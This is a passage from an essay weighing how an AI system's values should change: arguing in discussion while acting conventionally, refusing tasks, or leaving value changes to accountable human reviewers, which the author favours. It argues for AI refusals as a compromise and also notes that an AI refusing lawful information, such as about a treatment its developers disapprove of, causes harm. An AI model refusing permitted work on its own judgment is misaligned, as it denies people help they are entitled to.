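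A third possibility is for a system to question norms freely in discussion but act conventionally, which is roughly what Anthropic asks of Claude. People could then hear arguments against current opinion without the risk that the system might act on a bad one. This works well for an individual, whose private doubts hurt nobody. But for a system that talks to a hundred million people, discussion is one of the main ways it affects the world, and the two chatbots in the experiment did nothing except talk. A system could reduce its influence by giving the best arguments on several sides and asking what the user thinks, though this makes it less useful to someone who wants to know which argument is better.

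Following convention also harms people when the convention is wrong. In Ohio in 1858, a system that respected the law might have helped slave catchers find John Price. It could instead have refused to help them, without going as far as organising his rescue. Allowing a system to refuse is a sensible compromise, since people who disagree with a refusal can usually do the task themselves. But refusals can also do harm, for example if a system refuses to tell a patient about a lawful treatment that the system's developers disapprove of.

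The remaining option is to leave changes in a system's values to people who must explain their decisions and whom others can overrule or remove. They can investigate whether a change in opinion came from new experience, a campaign or the system's own influence, which isn't possible with a training method that uses only people's choices as data. They can also reverse a change that turns out badly. I think this is the best of the four options, and it fits well with dated rules, which need people to review them.

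It is also the slowest, and the people in charge will have their own interests. A company that sells its assistant to meat-eaters has a reason not to examine closely what the assistant tells them about pigs. Letting a government decide would remove that motive, but a government could use the rules to protect itself from criticism. Elections would help only the people who can vote in them, and many of an assistant's users live in other countries.

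Reviewers of the rules will also need evidence that the system has not already shaped. Complaints from users are useful, but some will repeat what the system told them, and users it has persuaded may not complain at all. Reviewers should therefore also talk to people who rarely use the system, particularly those harmed by a rule they did not choose. This would be easy to arrange now but will get harder if nearly everyone comes to rely on the same few systems.
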